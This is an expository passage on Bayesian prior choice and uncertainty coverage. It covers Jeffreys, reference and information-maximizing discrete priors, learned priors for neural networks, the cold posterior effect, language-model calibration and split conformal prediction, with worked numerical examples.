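Model comparison requires a proper prior, so Layton and colleagues had to cut off the Jeffreys prior. They set the limits where the training data ended for their emulators, which are neural networks that imitate a slow physics program. They accept that this choice makes the prior less objective, and they tested its effect by narrowing the ranges of w₀ and wₐ. The logarithm of the marginal likelihood changed by at most 0.1 with the Jeffreys prior, compared with 1.36 with flat priors.

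This test is reassuring about the limits it changed, but both narrower ranges still include the corner at w₀ = wₐ = 0, where the Jeffreys prior is largest. Excluding this corner could have a much larger effect, so the test does not show that the comparison is insensitive to every reasonable choice of limits. The analysis also avoids the bias that arises when a model has many barely measurable parameters, as neural networks often do.

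## Can a prior fitted to the amount of data replace the Jeffreys prior?

The dark-energy data constrained about ten parameters reasonably well. In many other scientific models, the data constrain a few combinations of parameters well and the rest barely at all. If the Fisher information matrix of such a model is invertible, the Jeffreys rule still gives a prior, but that prior depends heavily on parameters that hardly affect the data.

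The length of a parameter's range in standard errors measures how well the data can determine it. For a success rate p, the standard error after n tests is √(p(1 − p)/n). Adding up small steps from p = 0 to p = 1, each measured in standard errors, gives a length of π√n, or about 10 for ten tests. If a parameter's length is 0.1, all its values predict nearly the same data. In *Far from Asymptopia*, Abbott and Machta (2023) report that most scientific models have a few directions in parameter space much longer than 1 and many shorter than 1, with the short lengths often spread over many powers of ten.

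### Twenty-six decay rates

Suppose a radioactive sample contains equal amounts of d isotopes with unknown decay rates k₁, …, k_d. The average reading at time t is

y(t) = (e^(−k₁t) + … + e^(−k_d t))/d.

Abbott and Machta considered 26 readings at times between 1 and 5, each with normal noise of standard deviation 0.1. They analyzed the same readings with models that sum between 1 and 26 decaying exponentials, each with its own rate. Any such sum is a smooth falling curve, so after the first three or so, extra rates hardly change what the model can predict.

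With three rates, the Jeffreys prior gave a posterior that fitted the readings reasonably well. With 26 rates, a million draws from the prior all gave nearly the same curve. For the plotted dataset, the posterior's average prediction was more than 20 noise standard deviations from the best fit. This distance combines all 26 readings, so a single reading was typically off by about 20/√26, or four standard deviations. The readings were expected to give less than one bit of information about the parameters.

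The formula for the prior shows why the draws were so similar. If two rates are equal, a small change in either has the same effect on the data, so the determinant of the Fisher information matrix is zero. For readings at times 1, 2, 3 and so on, with as many rates as readings, the Jeffreys density is proportional to the product of |φᵢ − φⱼ| over all pairs of rates, where φ = e^(−k). With 26 rates there are 325 pairs, so nearly all the prior weight is on rates that are well spread out, which give similar average curves. The prior almost rules out a sample whose isotopes all decay at about the same rate.

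Abbott and Machta also tried an independent normal prior on the logarithm of each rate, which resembles a common default. It did better than the Jeffreys prior in the large models, but it also got worse as they added rates. They stress that this problem is not overfitting, because the extra parameters give the model almost no new ways to fit noise.

We can calculate the effect on coverage in one of their simpler examples. Suppose an engineer measures a quantity θ between 0 and 50 with a standard error of 1. The model has 25 other parameters, each of which can shift the data by at most θ/50 standard errors. The Jeffreys density is proportional to volume, so each extra parameter contributes a factor of θ, and the prior for θ alone is proportional to θ²⁵. This prior gives values below 25 a probability of 1 in 67 million. If the measurement is 10, the posterior mean is about 12.1. When the true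 value is 10, the 95% credible interval contains it in only about 37% of datasets, ignoring the other parameters' small effects on the data. Without the extra parameters, the prior would be flat and the coverage would be 95%.

Enough data would solve this problem, but collecting that much is often impossible. Repeating an experiment M times multiplies every length by √M. Abbott and Machta say that some parameter directions are commonly 10⁻¹⁰ times as important as the main one, so making up the difference would take 10²⁰ repetitions.

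### The most informative prior for a fixed number of tests

Bernardo's reference prior maximizes the information expected from unlimited repetitions of an experiment. Abbott and Machta instead maximize the information expected from the data the experimenter will actually collect. Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues illustrate the idea with a coin in *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* (2018). For one toss, or one test of an AI system, the best prior puts probability 1/2 on a success rate of 0 and 1/2 on a success rate of 1. The result then gives one bit of information about the success rate. Under the Jeffreys prior it gives 0.44 bits, because most success rates leave the result uncertain.

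With two tests, we can also find the prior by hand. Let D(p) be the expected excess loss over the planned tests when the true rate is p and the forecasts are based on the prior. The expected information is the average of D over the prior. If D were above this average at some rate, moving prior weight there would increase the information. So at the maximum, D equals the average wherever the prior has weight and is no higher anywhere else. This prior also minimizes the worst-case excess loss for the planned number of tests.

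1. Put weight w on p = 1/2 and divide the rest equally between p = 0 and p = 1.
2. Then D(0) = D(1) = log₂(4/(2 − w)), and D(1/2) = ½ log₂(1/(w(2 − w))). These are equal when w = 2/17, which gives an expected information of log₂(17/8), or 1.09 bits.
3. For any other rate, D(p) differs from this value by 2[4p(1 − p) − h(p)], where h(p) is the entropy of one test in bits. The bracket is zero at 0, 1/2 and 1 and negative everywhere else, so the condition holds.

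The best prior for two tests therefore has three points, with weights of about 0.44, 0.12 and 0.44. Mattingly and colleagues explain why such priors are nearly always discrete. If the prior had positive density over an interval, D would have to be constant there. With finite data, D is analytic, so it would then be constant everywhere, which is rarely possible. One exception is a model with an exact continuous symmetry, such as an unknown position on a circle, where the best prior is uniform.

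In *The Binomial Channel*, Favano, Baniasadi and colleagues (2026) prove that for any number of tests, the best prior for a success rate is unique and symmetric around 1/2, and that it puts all its probability on finitely many values, including 0 and 1. An engineer who uses it therefore always starts with some probability that the system never fails.

The expected information depends on the parameters only through the data they predict, so adding irrelevant parameters barely matters. If a direction is much shorter than one standard error, spreading prior weight along it adds almost no information. The prior's points then tend to lie on the edges of the parameter space, where the model reduces to a simpler one. Mattingly and colleagues show this for two isotopes measured at two times. When the noise is large, the prior has only two points, one where neither isotope decays and one where both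 decay instantly. As the noise falls, points appear first along the edge where the two rates are equal, then along the other edges and finally in the interior. In Abbott and Machta's experiment, the best prior gave essentially the same expected information for every model with more than three rates.

The worst-case losses differ even more. With 26 rates, the excess loss under the Jeffreys prior is more than 500 bits above its average for some parameter values. Under the best prior, the excess loss never exceeds its average, apart from small numerical errors.

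As data accumulate, the points get closer together and the prior approaches the Jeffreys prior, but only in the interior of the parameter space. Within about one standard error of an edge, the best prior stays discrete, so the Jeffreys prior's worst-case loss remains higher, as it did for AI systems that always pass.

The number of points needed is still partly unknown. For a success rate estimated from n tests, Favano and colleagues prove an upper bound of order n/2 and a lower bound of order √(n log log n). For a parameter measured with normal noise, whose range has length L, Mattingly and colleagues estimated numerically that the number grows as L^(4/3). *Super-Linear Growth of the Capacity-Achieving Input Support* (Wang, 2025) proves that it grows faster than L, but not how much faster. Wang also warns that rounding errors make numerical estimates unreliable, and notes that every group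 to publish one has found a different growth law.

### What does fitting the prior to the data plan cost?

Suppose two engineers watch an AI system pass its first test. The first planned only this test, so her prior allowed only p = 0 and p = 1, and she is now certain that the system never fails. The second planned two tests. He now gives p = 1 a probability of 15/17, or 88%, and p = 1/2 the remaining 12%, so he expects the system to pass the next test with probability 94%. They have the same model and data, but they reach different conclusions because he planned a second test, which has not happened yet.

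If the system then fails a second test, the first engineer cannot update, because her prior gave this sequence a probability of zero. She has to start again with the prior for two tests. The Jeffreys prior also changes with the stopping rule, but it is the same for any fixed number of identical tests.

Mattingly and colleagues accept this drawback. They point out that anyone who uses the Jeffreys prior may also have to change it after a second experiment of a different kind, which changes the posterior in a way that Bayes' theorem does not describe. They count additional repetitions as a different experiment too. In their view, the inability to repeat an experiment forever is an important limit on what we know, so it belongs in the description of the experiment.

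Fitting the prior to the amount of data is consistent with Bernardo's view that a reference prior is a convention for a particular experiment, but it makes the convention harder to follow. An engineer usually knows what kind of test she is running but may not know how many she will run, because she may well add more after seeing the first results. Two developers with the same model would also need to agree on a sample size before they could share a prior.

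The effect on coverage is more serious because, as Mattingly and colleagues acknowledge, a discrete prior very likely excludes the true parameter value. They do not consider this a flaw, since they think a useful theory leaves out details that the data cannot reveal. They compare using discrete values along a well-measured direction to rounding a number to as many digits as we can hope to measure.

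But the rounding is severe when there are few data. With two tests, the posterior after two passes puts probability 15/16 on p = 1 and 1/16 on p = 1/2, so the central 95% credible interval runs from 0.5 to 1. After one pass and one failure, the interval is the single point 0.5. If the true rate is 0.7, these intervals contain it only when the system passes both tests, which happens 49% of the time. The Jeffreys intervals contain it 91% of the time. The fitted prior avoids the distortion from irrelevant parameters, but it has poor coverage in this one-parameter problem, where the Jeffreys prior does well.

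It is unclear whether a prior fitted to the amount of data improves coverage in large models. Abbott and Machta tested an 11-rate model on 100 datasets and found that the average predictions were usually much closer to the best fit under their prior than under the Jeffreys prior. But they didn't measure how often intervals contained the truth. They also drew the datasets from their own prior's predictions, which favors that prior. Bowyer and colleagues' main test favored the flat prior in the same way. A stronger test would fix the decay rates at values between the prior's points and count how often the intervals for the curve contained the true curve.

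### Learning a prior by optimization

Finding the best prior exactly is hard even for small models. Abbott and Machta adjusted the positions and weights of the prior's points directly, and they say earlier numerical work had not gone beyond two parameters. Machine-learning researchers have tried approximations that need less computation.

Nalisnick and Smyth (2017), in *Learning Approximately Objective Priors*, replace the expected information with a lower bound that is easier to compute. Their main method works as follows:

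1. Choose a family of priors with adjustable settings, or a function that turns random noise into parameter values.
2. Draw a set of parameter values from the current prior.
3. For each value, consider the data it would produce, and compare their log-likelihood under that value with the highest log-likelihood under any value in a set of draws.
4. Change the settings to increase the average difference, and repeat.

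The difference is large when each parameter value produces data that would be unlikely under the other values. Nalisnick and Smyth tested the method on a success rate, the standard deviation of a normal distribution and the rate of a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of random events. The learned priors were close to the known Jeffreys priors, and in most cases closer than the priors from two older numerical methods.

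Nalisnick and Smyth then applied it to a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few hidden numbers and reconstructs them. The learned prior had several peaks and a variance of roughly 200, whereas developers usually use a standard normal prior, which has variance 1. The learned prior covered only the network's two hidden numbers. To calculate it, they drew the network's weights from a standard normal prior, so the objective prior depended on a conventional one.

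Abbott and Machta consider the bound too crude because in all their models it favors a prior with just two points, however small the noise. This can happen, for example, when we estimate a success rate p. If we take the highest likelihood over all possible rates, the bound can never exceed zero. It reaches zero only when the prior puts all its weight on p = 0 and p = 1, because the true rate then always fits the data best. This holds however many tests we run. Nalisnick and Smyth did not end up at this extreme because they took the maximum over a limited number of draws and restricted the family of priors, but their answer depends on these choices.

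Baillie, Van Biesbroeck and Gauchy (2025), in *Variational inference for approximate reference priors using neural networks*, extend the approach to models with several parameters. They use a one-layer neural network, separate from the model that receives the prior, which takes 50 random numbers as input and outputs draws from the prior. They train it by simulating datasets from these draws and adjusting the network to increase an estimate of the expected information or of a lower bound on it. They can also measure information with other divergences and add a constraint that makes an improper prior proper.

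Baillie and colleagues used a version of the same bound to learn a prior for the probabilities of four categories. The learned prior put more weight near the extremes than the Jeffreys prior does, as we would expect from the bound, but after 100 simulated trials the posterior was very close to the Jeffreys posterior. In a two-parameter model of earthquake damage, the posterior from 50 observations was also similar to the Jeffreys posterior, except in the tail of one parameter. The one-layer network could not produce a prior with the right tails, and the data do not correct for this at large values of that parameter. Baillie and colleagues say the result is only the most objective prior within the chosen family.

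### Four networks as a prior

Gao, Ramesh and Chaudhari (2022), in *Deep Reference Priors*, applied the idea to the weights of image classifiers. They represent the prior by K complete networks with equal probability. For a group of n unlabeled images, the expected information is

(entropy of the average prediction) − (average entropy of each network's prediction).

The information is large when every network is confident but the networks disagree. Gao and colleagues compute how it changes with each network's weights and train all the networks together. On CIFAR-10, they used four networks and groups of two images, and added a term for accuracy on the labeled images, so the training combined choosing a prior with fitting the data.

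Accuracy was 85.5% with 50 labeled images and 93.5% with 1,000. FixMatch, an established method that also learns from unlabeled images, reached 94.3% with 1,000 labeled images. Increasing the number of networks from 2 to 16, or the group size from 2 to 5, changed accuracy by only one or two percentage points.

These results show that the training method works, but they are weak evidence for the prior behind it. Gao and colleagues multiplied the first entropy by 0.1 instead of the 1 that the formula requires, which greatly reduces the reward for disagreement among the networks. They also blocked some of the training signal from lightly altered copies of the images. Without this step, accuracy fell to 10%, no better than random guessing among ten classes. Four equally probable networks can represent at most two bits of information, but the labels of two images with ten possible classes can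 carry 6.6 bits, which would take at least 100 networks to represent.

The table lists the choices that each method leaves to the analyst and the main test of the result.

| Study | What the prior covers | Choices left to the analyst | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nalisnick and Smyth | single parameters; two hidden numbers in an autoencoder | family of priors, number of draws, prior for the weights | distance from the Jeffreys prior |
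| Baillie and colleagues | two to four parameters in the main examples | form of the network, divergence, constraints, simulated sample size | distance from the Jeffreys prior and posterior |
| Gao and colleagues | all weights of an image classifier | number of networks, group size, weight of each term | classification accuracy |

None of these tests measures coverage. Closeness to the Jeffreys prior is indirect evidence of coverage in a regular one-parameter model, but not in a neural network. Accuracy is not evidence of coverage, because a classifier can be accurate and still badly overconfident.

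A better approximation might not help, because the criterion itself has two problems when the model is a flexible network. First, like the Jeffreys rule, it does not account for differences between functions that the planned data cannot reveal, such as the difference between the valley and the ridge in the exclusive-or task. Parameters that are irrelevant to one experiment may still matter a great deal for the next prediction.

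The second problem concerns the inputs in the plan. Suppose a network can give any combination of labels to n different images with near certainty. The prior that maximizes expected information then makes all combinations equally probable. The labels are therefore independent, and the network learns nothing about one image from the labels of the others. For two photographs that could each show a cat or a dog, this prior gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4, so learning that the first shows a cat leaves the second at even odds.

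The decay model avoids this problem because every choice of rates gives a smooth falling curve, so early readings help predict later ones. A flexible network is not restricted in this way. Gao and colleagues' method can still generalize from labeled images, but this may be due more to the architecture, the training procedure and the small number of networks than to the information criterion.

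## How are AI systems' uncertainty estimates produced now, and how much does the prior matter?

Hardly anyone uses a Jeffreys or reference prior for a large network. Developers of Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights, usually give each weight an independent normal prior with mean zero. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) reports that no theory favors this prior over the alternatives. The prior is convenient, and finding the weights with the highest posterior density under it is the same as training with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights.

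A Bayesian neural network predicts by averaging the predictions of many networks, weighted by their posterior probability. If half the posterior probability is on networks that give "cat" a probability of 0.9 and half is on networks that give it 0.3, the prediction is 0.6. The uncertainty in this prediction comes partly from the networks' disagreement.

### From weights to functions

A simple prior on weights gives a complicated prior on functions, because a network multiplies weights from different layers. The simplest case is a chain of linear units, whose slope is the product of its weights. With one weight and a standard normal prior, the slope is within 0.1 of zero with probability 8% and exceeds 3 in size with probability 0.3%. With two such weights, these probabilities become 22% and 2%. With ten, half of all draws have a slope within about 0.002 of zero, even though the variance is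 still 1. Adding layers therefore changes the prior on functions even if the prior on each weight stays the same.

Adding units to a layer has the opposite effect. Each output is then a sum of many independent contributions, so its distribution is nearly normal. Radford Neal showed in the 1990s that a network with one hidden layer approaches a Gaussian process as it gets wider, provided the weight variances shrink to match. Under a Gaussian process, the function's values at any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution, which makes the prior much easier to understand. Arbel and colleagues describe extensions to deep networks and to the attention layers of language models, but real networks have finite width and sometimes outperform their infinite-width versions.

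The standard normal prior also contains more information than it seems to. Fortuin points out that it concentrates the weights on a thin spherical shell. With a million weights, the prior implies a 95% probability that the weight vector's distance from the origin is between 998.6 and 1,001.4, though no engineer believes this.

### Approximating the posterior

Nobody can calculate the exact posterior of a large network, so developers approximate it. The Laplace approximation, described earlier, puts a normal distribution around one set of trained weights. In variational inference, developers choose a simple family of distributions and search it for the member closest to the posterior. In the common mean-field version, every weight has its own independent normal distribution.

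Mean-field approximations can distort predictions even when the prior and the likelihood are correct. Suppose y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ plus noise with standard deviation 1, both weights have standard normal priors, and we have ten observations, all at x₁ = x₂ = 1. These observations provide information about the sum of the weights but not their difference. A mean-field approximation can't represent the resulting correlation between the weights because it treats them as independent.

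| Input | Exact variance of the prediction | Mean-field variance |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 (same as the data) | 0.095 | 0.18 |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 (unlike the data) | 2 | 0.18 |

The mean-field approximation is too uncertain about familiar inputs and far too confident about unfamiliar ones. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that, in linear regression with this type of prior, the mean-field predictive variance averaged over the training inputs is never below the exact value. Most earlier work stressed only that the method underestimates uncertainty about the weights.

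A simpler method is to train an ensemble of several networks from different random starting weights and average their predictions. The prior matters only through weight decay, if the developer uses it. Arbel and colleagues report that ensembles typically outperform carefully designed Bayesian methods. One explanation is that separately trained networks end up at different peaks of the posterior and so represent more varied functions, whereas variational and Laplace approximations usually stay near a single peak.

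The choice of approximation can change whether uncertainty grows with network size. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, measured the disagreement between sampled networks with the same formula that Gao and colleagues' deep reference priors maximize. In one family of image classifiers, the disagreement grew with network size under a variational method but not under dropout, which generates the samples by randomly switching off units at prediction time.

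### The cold posterior effect

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found reason to doubt that better approximations to the posterior give better predictions, as they would if approximation were the only problem. They raised the posterior density to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature and T = 1 corresponds to Bayes' rule. At T = 0.5, every observation counts twice and the prior density is squared. With a flat prior, nine passes in ten tests then count as 18 in 20, and the 95% interval for the success rate narrows from 0.587–0.977 to 0.696–0.970.

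Wenzel and colleagues used a careful sampling method on a 20-layer image classifier. At temperature T = 1, its averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained in the ordinary way. Below T = 0.1 they improved greatly, and they were still better than the single network's at T = 0.0001. Lowering the temperature also reduced the calibration error. A classifier of film reviews did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues called this better performance at low temperatures the cold posterior effect.

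In a regular model with plenty of data, cooling to T = 0.1 shrinks a 95% interval to about a third of its width and reduces its coverage to about 46%. If cooling helps a neural network, there must be a problem with the prior, the likelihood or the approximation. Wenzel and colleagues also generated artificial data from networks drawn from the prior, and T = 1 worked best on these data, as we would expect when the true values come from the prior.

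Researchers have since found evidence for several causes:

- **The likelihood.** Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argue that common priors lead the model to expect much more random error in the labels than these datasets contain. Standard image collections have high-quality labels, so labeling the same pictures again would teach us little. Cooling makes the model behave more as if it knew this.
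- **Altered copies of images.** Developers often train on shifted or flipped copies of each picture. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) found that cooling was unnecessary for near-optimal performance, and that the effect came largely from these copies.
- **The approximation.** In the two-weight example, T = 0.52 reduces the mean-field variance at the familiar input to exactly the right value, 0.095. It also reduces the variance at the unfamiliar input to 0.095, where the right value is 2. Odgers and colleagues find that warming, with T above 1, brings predictions closer to the exact ones on unfamiliar data.

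The last cause is a concern for anyone who picks a temperature by testing on familiar data, because the temperature that improves the test score can make the system more overconfident on other data. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) argues that a need for cooling is neither surprising nor discouraging. That view is reasonable if the aim is accurate prediction, but less reassuring if we want to interpret the posterior as uncertainty about the truth.

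The remaining possible cause is the prior. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) looked for a better prior by examining the weights of ordinarily trained networks. In fully connected networks, where every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before, very large and very small weights were more common than under a normal distribution. In convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image, neighboring weights within a filter were correlated. The team then built priors with these features and sampled from the resulting posteriors, with each run making 2,700 passes through the training data.

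Heavy-tailed priors, which allow occasional large weights, made fully connected networks more accurate and removed the cold posterior effect. They improved the networks' calibration on pictures of clothing but worsened it on handwritten digits. In a larger image classifier, correlated priors improved accuracy but slightly strengthened the effect. A bad prior can therefore cause the effect, but it is not the only cause. Fortuin and colleagues don't expect one prior to suit every task, and heavy tails gave little or no benefit on their regression tasks. They also took the ideas for their priors from trained networks, which is closer to learning from experience than to deriving a prior from the model.

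### Four priors and seven methods

Fortuin and colleagues' sampling is too slow for routine use. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (November 2026), Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin asked whether the prior matters when developers use faster methods. They compared a normal prior with three heavier-tailed ones: Laplace, Student-t and Cauchy. They trained image classifiers on handwritten digits, clothing and small color photographs, at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷, and ran each combination three times. They left out altered copies of the images, which are one cause of the cold posterior effect.

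The choice of prior made little difference. For a given method and dataset, the accuracy curves for the priors largely overlapped at all temperatures, and the results for calibration error and log loss were similar. The differences between methods were much larger.

| Method | Approximate posterior | Sensitivity to temperature | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop, IVON | independent normal distribution for each weight | strong | weakest overall |
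| Linearized Laplace | normal distribution around trained weights | mixed | good log loss, poor calibration |
| Particle methods | several networks, kept apart in their weights | weak | strong, often as good as ordinary training or better |
| Function-space particle methods | several networks, kept apart in their predictions | slight, but clearer than above | strong, often as good as ordinary training or better |

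Cheng and colleagues advise developers to choose the method first, then tune the temperature on held-out data, and only then spend time on simple priors. This is sound advice for their setting, but trying many temperatures takes a lot of computation. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) proposes choosing one by maximizing a likelihood function instead.

The two studies are compatible. Fortuin and colleagues came closer to the exact posterior, where the prior has its full effect. A mean-field approximation gives every weight a normal distribution, whatever the prior, so much of the difference between priors may disappear. Fortuin and colleagues also found little sensitivity to the prior in their supplementary tests with mean-field inference.

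The choice of prior may still matter. Cheng and colleagues compared four priors that all treat the weights as independent and are symmetric around zero, and they kept each prior's settings, such as its width, fixed. They say that priors designed for an architecture or defined on functions could behave differently. They also tuned the training settings for accuracy, which may have hidden differences in uncertainty. Calibration error does not measure coverage at a fixed truth.

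### Scoring a prior by its forecasts

In *Position*, Melev and Kauermann (2025) propose judging a prior by its predictive coverage. For a given prior, they imagine drawing many training datasets, computing a 90% prediction interval for new outcomes from each, and recording how often the intervals contain those outcomes. They also define a stricter score, which is the coverage for the worst training dataset, and an intermediate one, which is the share of datasets with at least 90% coverage.

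One test of the idea used a linear regression with 20 coefficients and only 30 observations. The true coefficients came from a standard normal distribution. The prior for each coefficient was normal with variance 2, and its mean ranged from −10 to 10. As the prior mean moved away from zero, the coverage of the nominal 90% intervals fell to about 50%. The intervals did not widen when the prior conflicted with the data, because the posterior variance in this model does not depend on the prior mean.

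Melev and Kauermann report that coverage was below 90% even with a prior mean of zero. That prior is slightly wider than the true distribution of the coefficients, so it should give about 91%. The shortfall probably comes from simulation error, since they averaged only ten runs, but theory does predict the large fall in coverage at prior means far from zero.

They then repaired the intervals with 30 more observations:

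1. Compute the predictive distribution for each new observation from the existing posterior.
2. Start with a narrow central interval and widen it until it contains at least 90% of the new outcomes.
3. Use the same percentiles for future predictions.

This repair restored 90% coverage for prior means between −5 and 5, but it widened the intervals. By a rough calculation, they must be about 1.7 times as wide as the original ones at a prior mean of 5, and three times as wide at 10. At 10, only about one in a million draws from the predictive distribution would fall beyond each limit. Melev and Kauermann estimated the distribution from simulated draws, which included no values that extreme, so the repair failed. It also failed when they left an important variable out of the model.

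The proposal gives developers an external test for priors, but it doesn't identify a single prior to use. Many priors near the truth pass, and even some bad ones pass after recalibration. Interval width is then the more useful comparison. The scores also depend on the unknown distribution of the data, so we cannot derive the best prior from the model alone. Conformal methods, which the next section covers, use held-out data in a similar way but with firmer guarantees.

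### Why more data may not restore coverage

In a smooth model with a fixed number of parameters, credible intervals approach their stated coverage as data accumulate, whatever the prior. Melev and Kauermann argue that this result is of little use for modern networks, which often have far more parameters than observations. It can also fail even with unlimited data if the unknown is a whole curve.

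We can describe a curve by a list of coefficients that runs from its broad shape to its finer details. Suppose we measure 1,000 of these coefficients, each with a standard error of 1, and give each a standard normal prior. Each coefficient's posterior then has a mean of half its measurement and a variance of 1/2. A natural 95% credible set is a ball around the posterior means that contains 95% of the posterior probability.

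The coverage of this ball depends on the average squared size of the true coefficients, which has an expected value of 1 under the prior. The coverage is 97% if the average is exactly 1, 73% if it is 1.1, 27% if it is 1.2, and 4% if it is 1.3. Errors this small in the prior would hardly matter with a single coefficient, but with a thousand, the posterior distribution of the total error is so narrow that a slight mismatch is enough to put the truth outside the ball.

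More data do not solve the problem, because they also make it possible to estimate finer details. At every sample size, the prior and the data are about equally informative for some new group of coefficients, and the prior may be slightly wrong about how large those coefficients are. Dennis Cox proved a version of this in 1993 for regression with a smooth unknown function and a normal prior. For almost every function drawn from the prior, the coverage of the credible sets falls below any positive level at infinitely many sample sizes. David Freedman gave simpler examples in 1999. These results are consistent with the rule that coverage averages 95% over the prior, because different functions have poor coverage at different sample sizes.

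Later work found conditions under which credible sets do have good coverage. In 2013 Ismaël Castillo and Richard Nickl obtained correct coverage by giving less weight to fine details when measuring the distance between curves. In 2015 Botond Szabó, Aad van der Vaart and Harry van Zanten used the data to choose how smooth the prior should be, and enlarged the credible ball by a constant factor. In the example with 1,000 coefficients, enlarging the radius by 10% raises the coverage from 4% to over 99.9% when the average squared size is 1.3.

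Their result assumes that the curve's fine details are not much larger than its broader features suggest. Some condition like this is unavoidable, because no method can detect details too small to show up in the available data. They showed that the credible sets can be badly misleading for curves that violate their assumption.

For neural networks, most theory concerns contraction, a weaker property than coverage. A posterior contracts if it concentrates around the truth as data accumulate. *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (2024) proves that certain heavy-tailed priors achieve the best possible worst-case contraction rate. But a posterior can contract at the best rate and still have poor coverage if its center is slightly too far from the truth for its width. Arbel and colleagues cite one result on coverage, by Franssen and Szabó in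 2022. It applies to networks trained in the ordinary way, with a prior on only the last layer, so it leaves out uncertainty about what the earlier layers learned.

### Language models without an explicit prior

A large language model normally has one set of trained weights and no explicit prior over them. Developers and users get its confidence in other ways:

- **Token probabilities.** The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. On a multiple-choice question, we can read off the probability of each answer letter.
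- **Stated confidence.** We ask the model for a percentage along with its answer.
- **Repeated sampling.** We ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree.

These measures need not match. Agreement between samples also depends on the sampling temperature, which is different from the temperature of a posterior. Sampling temperature changes the probabilities of the next token but not the model's weights. If one of two answers has probability 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, halving the sampling temperature from its normal value of 1 squares the odds to 81 to 1. The model then gives that answer 98.8% of the time without having learned anything new.

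Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text, can give the model the equivalent of a prior. Suppose the text contains many logs of AI systems passing and failing tests. The success rate varies between systems, and the results within each log are exchangeable, so their order carries no information. The predictor with the lowest average log loss on these logs uses Bayes' rule, with the distribution of success rates in the text as its prior. If those rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its forecasts match those from the flat prior.

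This kind of prior comes from the training text, so two developers who use the same architecture but different text get different priors. An ideal predictor would be calibrated on average over text like its training data. As with any other prior, calibration on average does not guarantee good coverage for one system with a fixed success rate.

Further training can also worsen calibration, because developers then reward the model for answers that people prefer, not for accurate probabilities. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave a calibration error of 0.007 on multiple-choice questions before this stage and 0.074 after it. GPT-4 is several generations old, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and do not describe current models.

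Rosso and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how pretraining affects uncertainty. They further trained Phi-2, a small pretrained language model, to recognize duplicate questions and answer science questions. They adjusted only a small set of added weights and applied a Laplace approximation to those weights. In their image classifiers, uncertainty had usually fallen in a regular way as the training data increased, but in Phi-2 it stayed flat however much of the new data they used. They think the new data probably had little effect because there was so little of it compared with the pretraining data, much as a few tests barely change a very strong prior.

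That explanation is plausible, but the approximation covered only the added weights, so it could not capture uncertainty about what the model had learned in pretraining. The test also measured uncertainty, not calibration. If all the sampled versions of a model share the same pretrained weights, their predictions can be very similar and still be wrong.

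## Can AI systems have reliable coverage without a settled prior?

A developer can measure how far off a network's predictions are even if its prior and approximate posterior are both doubtful. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, uses these measurements to build prediction sets with guaranteed predictive coverage. The guarantee applies to any model, however poor, and to any sample size.

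### A cutoff from 19 errors

Suppose a neural network predicts a processor's temperature from its load, and the engineer has 19 readings that she did not use in training. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the version that people use most often, split conformal prediction. For 90% coverage, it works as follows:

1. Compute the network's prediction for each of the 19 readings.
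2. Score each reading by the size of the network's error.
3. Sort the scores and take the 18th smallest as the cutoff. With n readings, the rank is 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new load, report the network's prediction plus or minus the cutoff.

If the 18th smallest error is 3.1 degrees and the network predicts 74 degrees, the interval runs from 70.9 to 77.1.

The rule uses n + 1 because it counts the new reading along with the n held-out ones. With ten held-out readings, an interval set by the ninth smallest error would cover nine of those ten, but it would cover a new reading only 9/11 of the time, or 81.8%. The rule uses the tenth smallest error, which gives 10/11, or 90.9%. With fewer than nine held-out readings, the rank is larger than n and the interval is infinite.

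The proof assumes that the 19 readings and the new one are exchangeable, so every order of the 20 is equally probable. The engineer fixed the network before she saw any of the readings, so the 20 errors are exchangeable too. If there are no ties, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The interval contains the new temperature exactly when that rank is 18 or lower, so its coverage is 18/20, or 90%, and ties can only raise it.

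Exchangeability is also a symmetry. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) defines it as invariance under the group of permutations. The rank of the new error has the same distribution whatever process produced the data, so it serves as a pivot, as T did in the normal model. Unlike a change of units, reordering the readings leaves the parameters unchanged, so this symmetry provides coverage without restricting the prior.

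The 90% is an average over possible sets of held-out readings, and the engineer has only one set. If the readings are independent, her cutoff's coverage follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution, so it is below 80% for about 8% of such sets. With 999 held-out readings, coverage is nearly always between 87% and 93%.

### The same coverage from good and bad priors

A Bayesian can score an outcome by its posterior predictive density, the density the model gives it after averaging over the posterior. A low density means a poor fit. The same score can be used in full conformal prediction, which uses all the data for both fitting and calibration. This method adds each candidate outcome to the data, refits the model, and keeps the candidate unless it fits unusually poorly compared with the other points. *CBMA* (2025) explains that the predictive density is a valid score because the posterior doesn't depend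 on the order of the data. Refitting for every candidate is slow, but *Uncertainty Quantification for Quantum Fidelity Estimation* (2026) describes a shortcut that reuses the existing posterior samples, weighting each in proportion to the candidate's probability under that sample.

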